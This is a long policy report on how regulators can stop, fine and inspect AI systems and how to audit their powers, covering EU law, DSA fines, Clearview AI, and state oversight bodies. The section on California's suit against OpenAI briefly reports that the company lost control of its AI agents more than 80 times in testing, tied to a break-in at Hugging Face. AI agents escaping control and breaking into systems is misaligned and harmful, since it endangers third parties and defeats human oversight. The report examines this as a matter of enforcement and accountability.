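| Anthropic, 2026 | Export controls | Not public | Under 7 hours | Restored from 1 July, with conditions |

In the three fast cases, the company ran the system itself, and the regulator could threaten something the company valued, such as its permit or legal right to operate. None of the regulators had to inspect source code first.

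### Kill functions in automated trading

Even seven hours is far too long to let a runaway trading program continue, so EU law requires firms to have a way to stop it built into their systems. Under a 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, every firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To do that, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

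Several people can set off a cancellation:

- Staff at the trading firm with access to the function can use it at any time. The firm's compliance staff must have access themselves or be able to reach those people at all times.
- The exchange can cancel a firm's orders when the firm asks because it is technically unable to, or when it finds erroneous duplicate orders.
- The regulator can suspend the firm, after which the exchange cancels its orders.

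A second company controls the algorithm's access to the market and can cut it off, so the regulator never has to operate the firm's software.

Once a year the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, still work under stress. It runs the test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This guards against a stop command that works when trading is light but gets stuck behind a surge of faulty orders.

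A kill function can't reverse completed trades. A firm that cancels all its open orders may still hold shares it never meant to own, so it also needs a plan for selling them.

From December 2027 the AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a comparable procedure. The article gives this control to the deployer's staff, so an authority that wants the system stopped must issue an order. The article does not require a yearly stress test.

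The term "safe state" can be ambiguous. The Cruise car had already stopped when its software selected the side of the road as a safer place. Designers of a car, a trading program or a system that controls a patient's insulin have to work out in advance what stopping means, and an order simply to "stop" relies on their choices for this hardest part.

### Where orders fail

The most obvious limit on these orders is that a provider can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot control copies that people have downloaded. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. The order could affect DeepSeek's app but none of the copies. The R Street Institute makes the same point about export controls, which depend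 on physical goods passing through places where officials can check them. An authority can still ask the large download sites and cloud companies to remove an openly released model, which makes copies harder to find but doesn't affect those already on people's computers.

Other services may also depend on the system. When Fable went offline, so did any tool that sent its requests to Fable. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check aliases and fallback settings too, because software can call a model under another name without its users knowing. Rerouting requests to an older model keeps a service running, but the service may be untested with that model. Cornelißen recommends building software so that the model can be switched by changing a setting, and testing the alternative in advance.

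A public body may have no manual fallback. The invented benefits agency decides about 3,300 claims a day. If a caseworker needs half an hour for each, deciding them by hand would take about 1,670 hours of work a day, or about 210 caseworkers. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers after automating can't rehire and train them in a week. If the overseer learns this only when it wants to suspend the system, it won't be able to use its power to do so, even if the statute grants it.

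Orders are also harder to enforce against companies abroad. The Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a company without staff, assets or paying customers in Europe has little to lose by ignoring an order. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Regulation 2019/1020 partly addresses this problem. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to the website that offers it. Users can get round such a block, as they did in Italy in 2023, though many will not try.

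Last, an overseer often cannot tell whether the operator has obeyed. Anyone can see that a robotaxi has left the streets or that a chatbot refuses connections. Deletion is harder to verify, because a company can show an empty folder and keep a backup elsewhere. It might also have used the model's answers to train a second model, which the order may not clearly cover. The FTC relies mainly on written statements, backed by penalties for breaking its orders. A fix is harder to verify than a shutdown but easier than deletion, and overseers can test it, as government researchers did with Anthropic's new classifier. The Commission's Implementing Regulation helps a little by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings if measures prove ineffective, a provider breaks its commitments, or the Commission relied on false information.

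### The harm of a wrongful stop

Stopping a system that works properly also hurts people. An overseer with incomplete evidence can use a simple test:

stop if: chance that the fault is real × daily harm from the fault > daily cost of the stop

With invented weights, one day's delay to a rightful payment in the benefits case counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as 20. The fault causes 100 wrongful refusals a day, or 2,000 units. Suspending the whole system would delay about 2,670 rightful payments on the first day, or 2,670 units, and more each day as the backlog grew. Suspension would therefore be worse than the fault even if the overseer were certain the fault was real. If an old bug in version 4.1 delayed 40 payments a day, going back to that version would cause 40 units of harm a day, and the overseer should order the change as soon as it saw more than a 2 per cent chance that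 the fault was real.

The choice of order can therefore matter more than the strength of the evidence. Wrongly suspending Cruise's driverless cars would have done the public little harm, however much it cost Cruise, because passengers could take another taxi. Wrongly suspending Anthropic's Fable could have done more harm, because hundreds of millions of people had access to it, by Anthropic's count, and some were using it to defend computer networks.

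Safeguards against wrongful stops take time, and the law has to decide how much time to allow. EU product law gives the operator reasons, a hearing and access to a court, but lets the authority postpone the hearing in an emergency. The US export control statute gives far less protection, exempting most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public notice and court review of agency action. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Fortune (2026), the company has since offered to let federal authorities test new models before release. This might prevent some of these disputes, but it also gives the government more leverage over what the company releases.

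An expiry date would protect operators without slowing the first order. A regulator could stop a system immediately on thin evidence, and the order would lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator renewed it with written reasons. With a 14-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its order again on 26 June, the day it began to relax the order.

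## Fines and when they deter

A provider that refuses a Commission request to restrict or recall a model risks a fine, and it can weigh that risk in the same way as a warning letter. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm that cares only about money breaks a rule if:

gain from the breach > chance of a fine × size of the fine

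Suppose a firm with a turnover of €10 billion gains €40 million by skipping safety work that the AI Act requires. The highest fine for most breaches of the Act is 3 per cent of turnover, which here is €300 million. The firm would expect to profit from the breach if it put the chance of that fine below about 13 per cent (40 ÷ 300).

This assumes that the firm pays the maximum at once. Each row below adds one invented assumption to the rows above it.

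| Assumption | Expected cost of the fine today | Breach pays if the chance of a fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid at once | €300 million | 13% |
| The firm pays four years after the breach | €221 million | 18% |
| Courts cut the fine by a third on average | €147 million | 27% |
| The regulator collects only half the time | €74 million | 54% |

Delay lowers the cost of a fine because the firm can invest the money in the meantime, here at 8 per cent a year. Regulators often charge interest on late payment, but only from the date the fine falls due, so the firm pays no interest for the years of investigation.

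Under all three assumptions, the regulator would have to impose the maximum fine on more than half of such breaches to deter them. If it set the fine at €30 million, the breach would be profitable even for a firm certain of being caught.

### What the calculation leaves out

Firms rarely know how likely they are to be fined. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a provider can only guess. The person whose decision leads to a fine may also not be the one who pays it. For example, a product manager can earn a bonus for an early launch and leave before the shareholders pay the fine.

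Many breaches happen without anyone weighing the likely fine against the benefit. The benefits agency in the earlier example did not choose to misread payslips. A larger fine would have helped only if it had made the agency test its updates more carefully, and it might instead have given the agency another reason to monitor less.

A small fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. The study did not cover companies, but a firm that budgets for fines is treating them as a price in much the same way.

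The model can also understate deterrence, since a public finding may cost a firm customers and investors whatever the size of the fine.

### The ceilings in EU law

| Law and breach | Ceiling | For a firm with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99: banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | €700 million |
| AI Act, Article 99: most other duties | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
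| AI Act, Article 99: false or incomplete information to authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million |
| AI Act, Article 101: general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| Digital Services Act: breach of its duties | 6% | €600 million |
| Digital Services Act: false information, refused inspection | 1% | €100 million |
| Digital Services Act: daily penalty | 5% of average daily turnover | €1.37 million a day |

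Turnover here means worldwide annual turnover. Where the AI Act gives two figures, the higher one applies, except that Article 99 uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Article 99 also lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits agency may face no fine.

Article 99 covers fines imposed by national authorities. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the July 2026 amendments added Article 75c, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists as "Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments".

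*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a model provider if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

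Under Article 101, withholding information or access carries the same 3 per cent ceiling as any other breach. The DSA is weaker on withholding. A platform with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of €600 million if its data prove a breach, but only €100 million if it refuses to hand them over. The daily penalty takes a year to make up the €500 million difference.

### Why a continuing breach needs a daily penalty

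A single fine covers only past conduct, so a firm that has paid it can carry on without further penalty until the regulator completes another case. If the €40 million gain recurs every year and each case takes four years, the firm gains €160 million during each case.

A daily penalty, which EU law calls a periodic penalty payment, starts when the regulator has already found a breach and ordered the firm to end it. The firm therefore no longer has to guess whether it will be caught. It should stop if:

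daily penalty × chance of having to pay > daily gain

In the example, the breach earns the firm about €110,000 a day, and the DSA allows a penalty of up to €1.37 million a day. Stopping the breach is cheaper if the firm thinks the chance of having to pay is above 8 per cent. The penalty also grows with each day of delay, so the firm gains less by prolonging the case.

It is doubtful whether the AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 mentions these payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. A provider that refused access to its model for a year might therefore face only one fine, unless the Commission adopted a new decision to impose another.

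### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has fined at least three companies under the DSA, for a total of €870 million.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | X challenged it in the EU's General Court |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, 2026 | The Commission accepted an action plan on 26 October 2026 |
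| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Payment or appeal unclear |

X was fined for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that AliExpress had failed to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods, and received the largest fine under the DSA so far.

The total does not show how much the Commission has received, because a company that challenges a fine in the EU courts can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying. It is unclear whether Temu has paid. Temu's action plan may matter more than its €200 million fine. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the company will analyse its own risks, measure whether its safeguards work, and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods.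 It has four months to produce an interim assessment. These are mostly promises to study the problem, so the plan may not reduce illegal goods for some time.

Other cases have not led to a fine. The Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The European Commission (2026) listed a preliminary finding against TikTok in its news for November 2026.

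Data protection law has a longer record, which shows how far the collection of fines can lag behind their imposition. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, less than half of 1 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. Much of the money may still arrive, but late. In September 2026 the regulator fined Google €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026), over complaints that The Irish Times traces back as far as 2018. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, a €300 million fine paid after eight years costs about €162 million in present value.

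### Clearview AI: €100 million that nobody has collected

Clearview AI, a US company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It says it has more than 60 billion images.

| Country | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No challenge, no known payment |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No challenge, no known payment |
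| France, 2022–23 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Unpaid |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for not complying | No objection; regulator did not expect payment |
| UK, 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts in October 2026 |

France's regulator gave Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France's DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million for not complying*. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. In April 2023 the regulator charged it €5.2 million, equivalent to 52 days of the penalty, and told TechCrunch that the company had paid none of its penalties. Clearview had still not paid the French fine in September 2024, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

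The privacy group noyb puts Clearview's EU fines at roughly €100 million in total and says the company ignores the authorities. Clearview has no office in the EU, and US courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines. Its chance of having to pay is therefore close to zero, so a larger fine would do little to deter it. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison if they travelled to Europe.

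Clearview appealed only in the UK. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction over it, a higher tribunal partly reversed that in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. The main dispute is whether UK law covers a foreign company whose clients are foreign police forces (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview has argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*), so the fine may not be its main concern.

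American courts have changed Clearview's conduct more than European fines have. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and others under an Illinois privacy law, and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also ask a court to decide both whether a company broke the law and what it must do about it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took this route on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims:

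- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about how safely it tested its models.
- Its tests are a public nuisance, because they endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end these practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

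How the court counts violations will determine whether that sum matters. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation per incident, 80 incidents and two defendants would bring a penalty of $400,000. If the court instead counted each misleading message to customers, the penalty could be thousands of times higher. In an earlier California case over pelvic implants, the courts counted individual marketing communications, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty was about $302 million.

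Making a firm give up its profits from a violation would remove the gain, but this alone can't deter a calculating firm. If the firm only has to return the €40 million when it is caught, it loses nothing by trying.

A lawsuit has two advantages over the AI Act here. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices generally, so the state does not have to overcome an exemption for testing before release. Court-enforced pre-trial disclosure may also produce documents OpenAI has withheld. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

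California has to prove its case against OpenAI, and public nuisance is a largely untested claim against an AI developer. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. In early December the case was three weeks old and the allegations were unproven. California went to court 47 days after serving a subpoena, but a final judgment could take years.

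Other plaintiffs are taking the same approach. Four days before California sued, a group of non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order but no money. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, many with claims like those Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If several courts issue different orders about the same product, OpenAI may find it hard to obey them all.

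### Larger fines or more inspections?

In Becker's formula, the chance of a fine and its size matter equally. If the firm in the example sees a 5 per cent chance of a €300 million fine, the expected cost is €15 million and the breach is still profitable. Tripling either the chance or the fine raises the expected cost to €45 million, which deters the breach. Becker pointed out that raising the fine is cheaper than raising the chance of one, which requires paying for more inspectors.

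Evidence from other fields mostly favours raising the chance of being caught over raising the fine. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency sharply increased its penalties for hazardous waste violations. Sarah Stafford, in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (2002), found that violations fell, but by much less than penalties had risen.

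*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the state picked the workplaces at random, this is strong evidence that the inspections caused the fall.

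Inspections achieve much less when no penalty follows. Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories fell by 19 to 24 per cent a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but found no such effect after inspections without one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with a pollution regulator that more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants. Average pollution barely changed. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, and it had already been finding most of them, so the extra inspections uncovered many breaches that it did not punish.

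A fine also affects firms that did not receive it. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine on a US paper mill for water pollution reduced violations across its state by about two-thirds the following year. Publicity can have a similar effect. Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), estimated that one press release about a serious workplace safety penalty improved compliance nearby as much as 210 inspections would.

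Good data can reduce the need for inspections. In a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, Kleven and colleagues (2011) found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks reported directly to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Letters warning of an audit raised the income people declared, and the increase was larger when the letter said an audit was certain than when it gave a 50% chance.

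None of these studies compared higher fines with more inspections in the same group of firms, so the ranking is an inference. The ranking applies best to employers that use hiring tools, because there are many of them, they do similar things, and each can learn from a neighbour's fine. An authority could inspect a random sample of these employers every year, fine those in breach and publish the results.

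These findings apply less well to the few companies that build frontier models. Haviland and colleagues found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and the leading AI developers are far larger. A factory inspector can also recognize a missing machine guard, while an evaluator may examine a model for weeks without knowing whether it has a dangerous fault. If inspectors miss most faults, more frequent visits add little to the chance of a fine, and the AI Office would gain more from better access and better tests.

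## Checking from laws and budgets whether an overseer has the powers it needs

An overseer's powers and resources are documented, so outsiders can check many of them before a crisis. Statutes and mandates show what the overseer may do, while budgets and staffing plans give some idea of how often it could use those powers.

### Reading the law one power at a time

A general label such as "independent regulator" can cover very different powers, so it is safer to check each power separately:

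1. List the powers the job requires. For a running system, these usually include getting data, inspecting, ordering a change and penalising refusal.
2. Find the current legal text for each power and note its date. Summaries often leave out the exceptions.
3. Record who holds the power, over whom, what triggers it, and what happens if someone refuses to comply.
4. If no text turns up, write down where and how you searched. A complete search that finds nothing is a finding. An incomplete one leaves the answer unknown.
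5. Ask a second person to code the same texts separately, then compare.

The conditions for demanding data and the remedy for refusal need the most careful reading. An overseer that may demand logs only when it suspects a breach can't get them if it needs those logs to form the suspicion. A duty to answer the overseer is not much stronger than a request if the law sets no penalty for refusing.

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, is a good test case. If it heard that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had a system that was picking the wrong people for surveillance, the following provisions of the Justice and Security Act 2013 would determine what the committee could do.

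| Power needed | Legal text | Held over | Trigger | Limit or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Schedule 1 | MI5, MI6, GCHQ | The committee asks | A minister can veto disclosure; no penalty |
| Examine one operation | Section 2(3) | The same agencies | The operation has ended and is of significant national interest, or the prime minister asks | Otherwise only what the agencies volunteer |
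| Publish findings | Section 3 | Not applicable | At least once a year | The prime minister can have harmful material removed |
| Order the system changed or stopped | None in the Act | Nobody | None | None |

The committee could therefore ask about the system and report on it, but could not order GCHQ to switch it off. This finding covers only the committee. A full check of British law would also code the office of the separate Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose judicial commissioners must approve many surveillance warrants.

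### The same questions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues applied a similar method to rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They chose places without a frontier AI developer, which left out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting.

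Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, and confirmed that provisions were absent in 205 cases. Before recording an absence, a researcher had to search every listed type of official source and submit the results to an outside expert. South Africa had no provision in any of the four areas; its government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April.

| What they counted | Result |
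|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 85 of 382 (22%) |
| Evaluation provisions in binding law | 6 of 136 |
| Governance bodies that are dedicated AI regulators | 9 of 144 |
| Dedicated AI regulators without enforcement powers | 5 of 9 |
| Jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI | 11 of 20 |
| Of those, jurisdictions whose evaluation body can act on its findings | 1 of 11 |

Of the six "regulators", only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. The other five are the UK's AI Security Institute and similar institutes in Canada, Germany, India and Australia. The British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

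Still, 48 per cent of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, though most of the 144 existed before they were given an AI role. A financial supervisor, for example, can use its ordinary powers to discipline a bank over a faulty credit model. But those powers rest on older rules, which may not require anyone to report a model failure unless it causes a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction.

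Separating testing from enforcement also has an advantage, because a company may show more to an institute that cannot punish it. But the institute then depends on the company's goodwill for access and on another authority to act on what it learns.

The 22 per cent share of binding provisions is less exact than it looks. Each section of a document has its own record, so a law that spreads a duty over five sections counts five times. A Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts is also counted as binding law in the findings but labelled "soft law" in the list of sources. Reclassifying its ten or so provisions would lower the binding share to about 20 per cent. Most provisions would still be non-binding, so the main finding would hold.

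Each jurisdiction had a single researcher, so comparisons between countries depend on five people reading the codebook the same way. Language models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction, which guards against missed laws better than a second coder working from the same documents would.

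### Turning documents into scores

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose scoring all of a country's official AI documents together, as they stood on a fixed date. The framework has 25 criteria in five categories, with each sub-criterion scored from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). Two criteria matter most for an overseer's powers:

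- Institutional capacity and authority covers the body's mandate, legal authority, staff, expertise, funding and independence, and how it coordinates with other bodies.
- Enforceability covers whether a rule is binding, how anyone would detect a violation, and what corrections, sanctions and appeals follow.

A scorer may give a 1 only after a defined search finds nothing. If the evidence is too poor to tell, the item is "not scorable" and is left out of the average.

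The weak point is the averaging. Each category carries 20 per cent of the total, and the category with these two criteria has six in all, so each counts for about 3.3 per cent. Take an invented country that scores 5 on everything except these two, where it scores 1:

overall score = 5 − (2 × 0.033 × 4) ≈ 4.7

A country with no body able to enforce anything would score close to perfect. The category alone would still average 3.7. If the evidence on the two criteria were missing instead, those criteria would be excluded and the total would rise to 5. To guard against this, the framework requires scorers to publish the category results and the share of items they could score, but many readers will look only at the total.

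So far Prabhakar and colleagues have published only illustrative scores for legal force. They give the EU's and South Korea's AI laws a 5 each and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. Nobody will know how often scorers agree on harder questions, such as independence, until several people separately score a complete set of documents.

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon, and they check whether six existing bodies could receive such a notice. They first scored the bodies on five general features, including access to secret material and the power to compel answers, and five of the six seemed largely ready. They then asked whether each body could review a particular operation that was planned or under way.

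| Body | Legal access to secret material | Can compel answers | Can receive a report on a current operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | No |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes, for covert action |
| Indian defence committee | No | No | No |
| German intelligence oversight panel | Partly; government can refuse | No | Partly |
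| French intelligence delegation | Yes | Limited | No |
| Australian intelligence committee | Yes | Yes | No |

On this reading, only the American committees qualify. Australia's statute gives its committee access to the agencies' secrets but bars it from reviewing operations that "have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken". Malik and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between access and operational review, since governments agreed to share secrets on condition that legislators stayed out of current operations.

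That is plausible for Britain, France and Australia, but six cases are too few to establish a pattern. The American committees have both access and review, the Indian committee has neither, and Germany falls in between. Malik and colleagues also infer the bargain from the wording of the statutes. Evidence from the debates that produced those statutes would be more convincing.

Two of the paper's readings are also too strict. The British committee may examine a current operation if the prime minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information, so it could lawfully receive a notice, though it has no right to one. In the United States, section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. The paper compares the 48-hour deadline for reporting raids on named people only with a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations.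 The section 395 notice comes after the operation, so it would not meet the proposed standard, but the gap is smaller than the paper suggests.

Malik and colleagues tested their coding using three separate instances of a language model. The instances agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but poorly on the power to compel answers (0.24). The low figure is understandable because the British committee can demand information but a minister can refuse it, which one coder might call "yes" and another "partly". The instances matched the human coding exactly in only 53 per cent of cells, often choosing "partly" where the humans had chosen "yes".

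This probe could not have caught an overlooked law, because the models worked from statutes the authors had named. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. A lawyer from each country would have been a better check.

Despite its faults, the narrower scheme is more useful for judging whether a given body can do a given job. One specific question reversed the ranking based on general features. An average also hides the lack of an essential power, which strength elsewhere cannot make up for, so a scorer should report the lowest score on any essential power alongside the mean.

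Canada's law offers a possible way to close the gap Malik and colleagues describe. A minister can block the country's committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would harm national security. But the minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

### Staff, money and reach

Schwab and colleagues recorded only overseers' powers and say they did not check staff, budgets or technical skill. Checking those requires a second search through different documents.

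| Resource | Where to look | Evidence for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Staffing plans, vacancies | 36 people in the model evaluation unit, July 2026 |
| Budget | Several years of budgets, fee rules | Can recover enforcement costs from operators that broke the rules |
| Expertise | Job adverts, tenders, contracts | Outside contractors for assessing systemic risks |
| Independence | Rules on appointment, dismissal and instructions | Part of the Commission, which also makes AI policy |
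| Reach over foreign firms | Territorial scope, local representatives, treaties | Law covers foreign providers; collecting from them is harder |

A staff number means little until someone compares it with the workload. A rough estimate is:

evaluations a year = staff × share of time spent on them × working days ÷ person-days per evaluation

If the 36 people in Stan's count work 220 days a year, spend 60 per cent of their time on evaluations and need 400 person-days for each one, they can complete about 12 a year. The other inputs are invented, but the Office could publish the real values. If 30 models a year needed a full evaluation, the unit could cover fewer than half.

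The figure of 36 is more than four months old, and recruitment may have changed it. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap. Schwab and colleagues note that METR, which also analysed part of the Hugging Face break-in, has a contract to help the Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, one of five systemic risks covered by such contracts. But METR also evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, which raises the usual concerns about experts' independence. The Office also still needs staff who can judge a contractor's work.

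The power to recover costs is of limited help because the money arrives only after the Office has found a breach. It cannot pay for the staff who look for breaches, and the Office recovers nothing from an investigation that clears a company. Cost recovery could also give an overseer a financial reason to find fault. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. This income is steadier because it does not depend on finding a breach, so the Commission can plan around it.

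The documents are mixed on the Office's independence. The Office belongs to the Commission, so political leaders can weigh a case against trade or diplomacy. Commissioner Virkkunen is seeking an international agreement on AI security despite resistance from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. According to Uuk, she has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules in the meantime. This stated intent is reassuring, but a law barring instructions in individual cases would be stronger protection.

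For foreign firms, the law's territorial scope is only the first thing to check. The EU's rules clearly covered Clearview AI, but the company did not pay its fines. It is more useful to check whether the firm has assets, staff or customers that the overseer could reach, or whether another country's courts would help. South Korea's AI law requires certain foreign providers to name a domestic representative, which gives the regulator someone to serve papers on but not necessarily any assets to seize.

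### Counting the national authorities

The AI Act also needs national authorities, and counts of how many member states have them depend heavily on the measure used. The March 2026 count of eight included only member states that had notified a single contact point. This is a narrower measure than having chosen an authority, because a government can choose one and be late to notify.

A coder who asked only whether Denmark had an authority in August 2026 could justify answering yes or no. Denmark had passed a law in May 2025 naming authorities to enforce the Act's bans. But on 6 August 2026, four days after new disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes began, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The missing supervisor was presumably the one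 for the newer duties.

The March count is too old to show the position in December, and the Danish report updates it for only one country. A useful update would list, for each member state, the authority responsible for each group of duties, the law that appointed it, the date its powers began, and its staff. A single total for the Union leaves out these details, which matter because, for example, an authority that can act only on banned practices cannot help a Danish user deceived by a chatbot.

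### What documents cannot settle

Legal maps go out of date quickly, and one without dates would show some bodies with powers they had already lost. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) covers 409 laws and policies on online misinformation, each coded on more than 70 variables. By the end of 2025, governments or courts had repealed, withdrawn or struck down 34 of them.

The same wording can also have different force in different countries. Japan has no binding law in Schwab and colleagues' data, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is formally advisory, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Ranking countries strictly by the legal status of their rules would place both too low. It is just as easy to rank a place too high, as New York City's enforcement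 of its hiring law showed.

Unused powers are the hardest to interpret, because the record of use doesn't show why they weren't used. By early December 2026 the Commission had not restricted or recalled any AI model. Providers may have complied because they feared it would, the Commission may be reluctant to act, or four months may have been too short to build a case.

Other documents can help explain why a power has gone unused. An overseer that intends to use a power normally writes a procedure for it, decides who may sign the order and trains staff to carry it out. The Commission adopted detailed procedural rules before its powers over models began, which suggests it was preparing to use them and makes neglect less likely. The most useful number is how often the conditions for using the power arose. If an authority received 50 well-supported reports of serious breaches in a year, ordered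 nothing and saw no improvement, the power is probably dormant. If it received two, and both companies fixed the fault after a warning letter, the threat of an order may have been enough.

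## Testing whether the powers work in practice

A test can often show whether an unused power would work, which documents can't do. The tester has the overseer use the power under controlled conditions, or reviews cases in which the overseer has already used it.

| Test | What the tester does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Test complaint | Reports an invented problem as a member of the public would | Whether a warning reaches the right team |
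| Repeat inspection | Checks the same systems again without relying on the first result | How many faults the overseer's staff miss |
| Closed-case trace | Follows finished cases from complaint to remedy | Whether anyone fixed the fault |
| Enforcement count | Compares orders and fines with the likely number of breaches | What share of breaches leads to action |
| Timed exercise | Times a data request or an order to stop | Where the delay arises |

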